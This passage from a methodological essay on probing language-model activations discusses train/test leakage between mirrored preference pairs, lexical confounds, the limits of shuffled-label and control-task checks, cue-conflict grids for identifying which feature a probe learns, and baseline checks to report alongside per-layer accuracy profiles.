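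One probe used the difference between the chosen and rejected activations, with each pair mirrored as in the study by Sinha and colleagues. The original split assigned the mirrored copies independently, so copies of the same pair could land in both training and test, and the probe scored 84.5%. It scored 61.5% in the corrected evaluation, which kept each pair on one side of the split. This makes it more likely that a similar leak inflated the scores of Sinha and colleagues.

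Another of Kirin's probes classified single replies. In the original split, 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. The probe learned features of the shared conversation and tended to give these test replies their partners' labels, which were always wrong. It scored 21.75%. The first version treated this as evidence that the model encodes preference only as a comparison between replies. With a correct split, the probe scored 54.9%.

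A score far below chance is therefore a warning of leakage. For the compositional moral pairs, Reblitz-Richardson took the word-count classifier's score to be its accuracy or one minus its accuracy, whichever was larger. This prevents a reversed classifier from making the floor look too low, but it would also turn 21.75% into 78.25% and hide the warning. Researchers should therefore report the raw score as well.

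Two other mistakes had large effects in Kirin's work. A separate evaluator, which compared two replies directly, had 94.9% accuracy when the preferred reply always came first and 19.2% when it always came second. Averaging its scores for each pair over both orders gave 64.7%. In the second version's probe experiments, the software cut off the end of long conversations, where the replies differ, which made 615 of 8,000 test pairs identical. Another 34 pairs were already identical. The code counted all 649 ties as errors, which lowered the probe's accuracy by about four points.

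Kirin's corrected results also suggest that length alone does not explain the weak success of probes on HH-RLHF. Choosing the longer reply was right for only 51.8% of the test pairs, and a classifier that combined length with the size of the activations reached 52.9%. The probe was 8.6 points better. However, Kirin did not test a word-count classifier, so vocabulary could still account for some of the difference.

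### Why shuffled labels miss the problem

Many studies check a probe by training it again on shuffled labels. The control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, is a stricter method. As *Model Internal Sleuthing* describes it, each distinct word form gets a random label, and the researcher trains an identical probe to predict those labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

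These checks measure how much a probe can memorise. They don't test whether the real labels follow the words. Imagine a probe that uses nothing but the contrasting word in each moral sentence:

| Training labels | Test words also occurred in training | Test words are new but similar |
|---|---|---|
| Real | High accuracy | High accuracy |
| Shuffled across texts | About 50% | About 50% |
| Random for each word | High accuracy | About 50% |

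Shuffling also breaks the link between words and labels, as it did in the ambition experiment, so a probe that uses only words passes this control.

If each word gets a random label, the control probe can memorise that "betrayed" is 0 and "greeted" is 1. If the same words occur in the test set, control accuracy is high and selectivity is low. This would happen even if the real probe relied on context, because control accuracy depends only on whether the activations identify the words. If the test words are new, control accuracy falls to chance, and a probe that relies on word similarity again looks selective.

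*Model Internal Sleuthing* illustrates how hard low selectivity is to interpret. Its probes identified a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", with 80% to 100% accuracy in the early layers, yet selectivity was near zero throughout. The information was available, but the probes could learn random labels for word forms almost as well.

Studies from 2026 still use this kind of measure. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) trained mean-pooled probes on political parties' positions to forecast elections, and chose layers between 50% and 90% of a model's depth partly by comparing selectivity. Parties also differ in the topics and words they use, and selectivity wouldn't show whether the probes relied on those differences.

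Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, used shuffled ratings as a control for probes of 58 properties of words, such as emotional tone and concreteness. Vocabulary isn't a confound there, because the properties belong to the words. But selectivity, the real probe's score minus the shuffled probe's, can still distort the comparison between layers. The study measured fit by $R^2$, which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average, and the shuffled probes scored between −0.58 and −0.01. Subtracting a negative score raises selectivity, so a layer where the shuffled probe overfits badly can look better even though the real probe does no better there.

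A control can detect the lexical confound only if it keeps the relation between words and labels and removes the model's computation, as a text-only classifier does.

### Finding out which cue a probe follows

If two cues always agree in a dataset, researchers can test which one a classifier learned by creating examples where they disagree. A 2026 experiment on Qwen3-1.7B did this with a four-cell grid, one cell for each combination of the two cues. In one case, the researchers trained classifiers to distinguish Spanish code from English prose, then tested them on Spanish prose and English code. A classifier that had learned to detect language would put the Spanish prose in the same class as the Spanish code, while one that had learned to detect code would put the English code there instead.

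The researchers repeated this for 663 pairs of features drawn from a list of 37, with each pair in both possible alignments. They gave every feature a strength $s$, much like a chess rating, such that

$$\text{preference for feature } f \text{ over feature } g \approx s_f - s_g$$

where the preference is a difference in log-odds, averaged over the two test cells. For mean-pooled probes, these strengths correctly predicted which feature would win in 96.5% of pairs that the researchers had left out when they estimated them.

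A feature's strength for a mean-pooled probe closely matched how far it moved the average activation. Language was among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest. Lying and sycophancy stayed near the bottom at every layer. This fits the idea that averaging favours differences that affect many words. When a value and a more visible cue predict the same label, a mean-pooled probe will probably learn the visible cue. Naming the intended feature in the prompt barely changed this for probes, though it often helped when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model. The researchers had not reviewed the code in detail and thought at least one of their conclusions was probably wrong, so the exact ranking deserves some caution.

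The same grid could measure the lexical confound directly. One feature would be whether a character is honest and the other whether the story contains words such as "sorry" and "admit". The researcher would train a probe at each layer on honest stories with these words and dishonest stories without them, then test it on the other two combinations. If the early probes classified stories by the words and the later ones by honesty, the layer where this changed would be more informative than the first layer with high accuracy.

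Natural data can supply some of the missing cells. *Style over Substance* reports results separately for the 552 pairs whose labels contradict the rule based on source. A classifier that used only that rule would score zero on them. But the necessary examples are often rare. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) studied whether a model had decided to answer "walk" or "drive" before it wrote the answer. To check whether the readings reflected nearby words, Jo sorted 110 of them by the words around each position. Both "walk" and "drive" were nearby in 89 cases, which left few cases where only one was.

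### What to report with a layer profile

These checks apply to same-multiset pairs with separate vocabulary for training and testing. In the other designs, the first two scores can be well above 50%, and the probe's accuracy has to exceed them.

| Check | Expected score | What another score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier on single tokens | 50% | The token lists differ |
| Mean-pooled probe at layer 0 (the static-embedding baseline) | Exactly 50% | Different tokens, unequal averaging or a coding error |
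| Text classifier on adjacent tokens | About 50% | Frames or phrases reveal the label |
| Choosing the more probable side | About 50% | Fluency or plausibility reveals the label |
| Probe on an untrained model | About 50% at every layer | The architecture alone makes a cue available |

All of these should use the probe's splits, with both sides of each pair in the same split. Every comparison at layer 0 is a tie, apart from rounding errors, so ties should count as half correct. Code that counts only positive differences as correct will report a score near 0% there.

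An untrained model is a useful comparison because attention with random weights still mixes words according to their order. If a probe on the untrained model scores well, word order alone is probably enough to separate the pairs. A low score is less informative, since training also organises the embeddings of ordinary words. Reblitz-Richardson's checkpoint from before training was the untrained comparison for the moral pairs.

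Steering studies can use input embeddings as a baseline too. Wang and colleagues built a vector from the embeddings of the target words and compared it with the vector from their clue lists. On a scale from 0 to 2, another model rated the embedding vector's effect at 0.43 and the clue vector's at 1.28. The comparison probably favours the clue vector, because Wang and colleagues added both at layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, where a direction taken from layer 0 may not have the same meaning.

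The results should include accuracy at every layer, not just at the peak, with the text-only floors on the same plot. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that probes on words taken from real sentences stayed at 80% to 90% of their best selectivity through much of the network. The best layer is not very informative in such cases. Words without context gave more variable profiles with later peaks, so the analysis is also worth repeating with another readout.

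The centre of mass weights each layer by how far its selectivity exceeds that of the worst layer. This is better than weighting by raw accuracy, which puts the centre of any flat profile near the middle layer. But when a profile is nearly flat, the remaining differences between layers may be mostly noise.

Small test sets make all these comparisons uncertain. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* notes that a perfect score on 16 examples has a 95% confidence interval that extends down to about 79%. A probe with a true accuracy of 86%, equal to the word-count floor, would get all 16 right about 9% of the time ($0.86^{16} \approx 0.09$), and picking the best of 16 layers makes a perfect score more likely.

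### The costs of stricter pairs

Stricter designs produce pairs that look less like ordinary preference data. Few real answers differ only in word order, although people do write sentences like "the truth, not what she wants to hear". A probe might fail on such pairs because the model processes unusual sentences poorly, even if it represents honesty well in normal text. The reversed verb makes this problem worse, since "I will hide from her what she wants to hear" is grammatical but odd.

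Same-multiset pairs suit distinctions that depend on who did something, what someone chose or which fact goes where, but many concepts don't fit this format. The pairs can't express verbosity, because both sides have the same length, and they can express only a small part of toxicity or politeness, which depend heavily on particular words. Results for the concepts that fit may not apply to the others.

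Each pair also takes more work, and the pairs are hard to vary. Inserting new nouns into "X, not Y" could produce thousands of pairs, but they would all test the same construction. Fifty pairs in each of ten constructions would be more informative than 5,000 in one, since the number of constructions limits how well a researcher can test transfer.

It makes sense to use a large set of natural pairs, with their lexical floors, alongside a smaller set in which both texts in each pair contain the same words the same number of times. If a probe trained on the natural pairs also succeeds on the smaller set, it has learned something that doesn't depend on word counts. If it fails, the researcher can train a new probe on part of the smaller set and test it on the rest. Success would show that the information was available but the first probe had relied on an easier cue.
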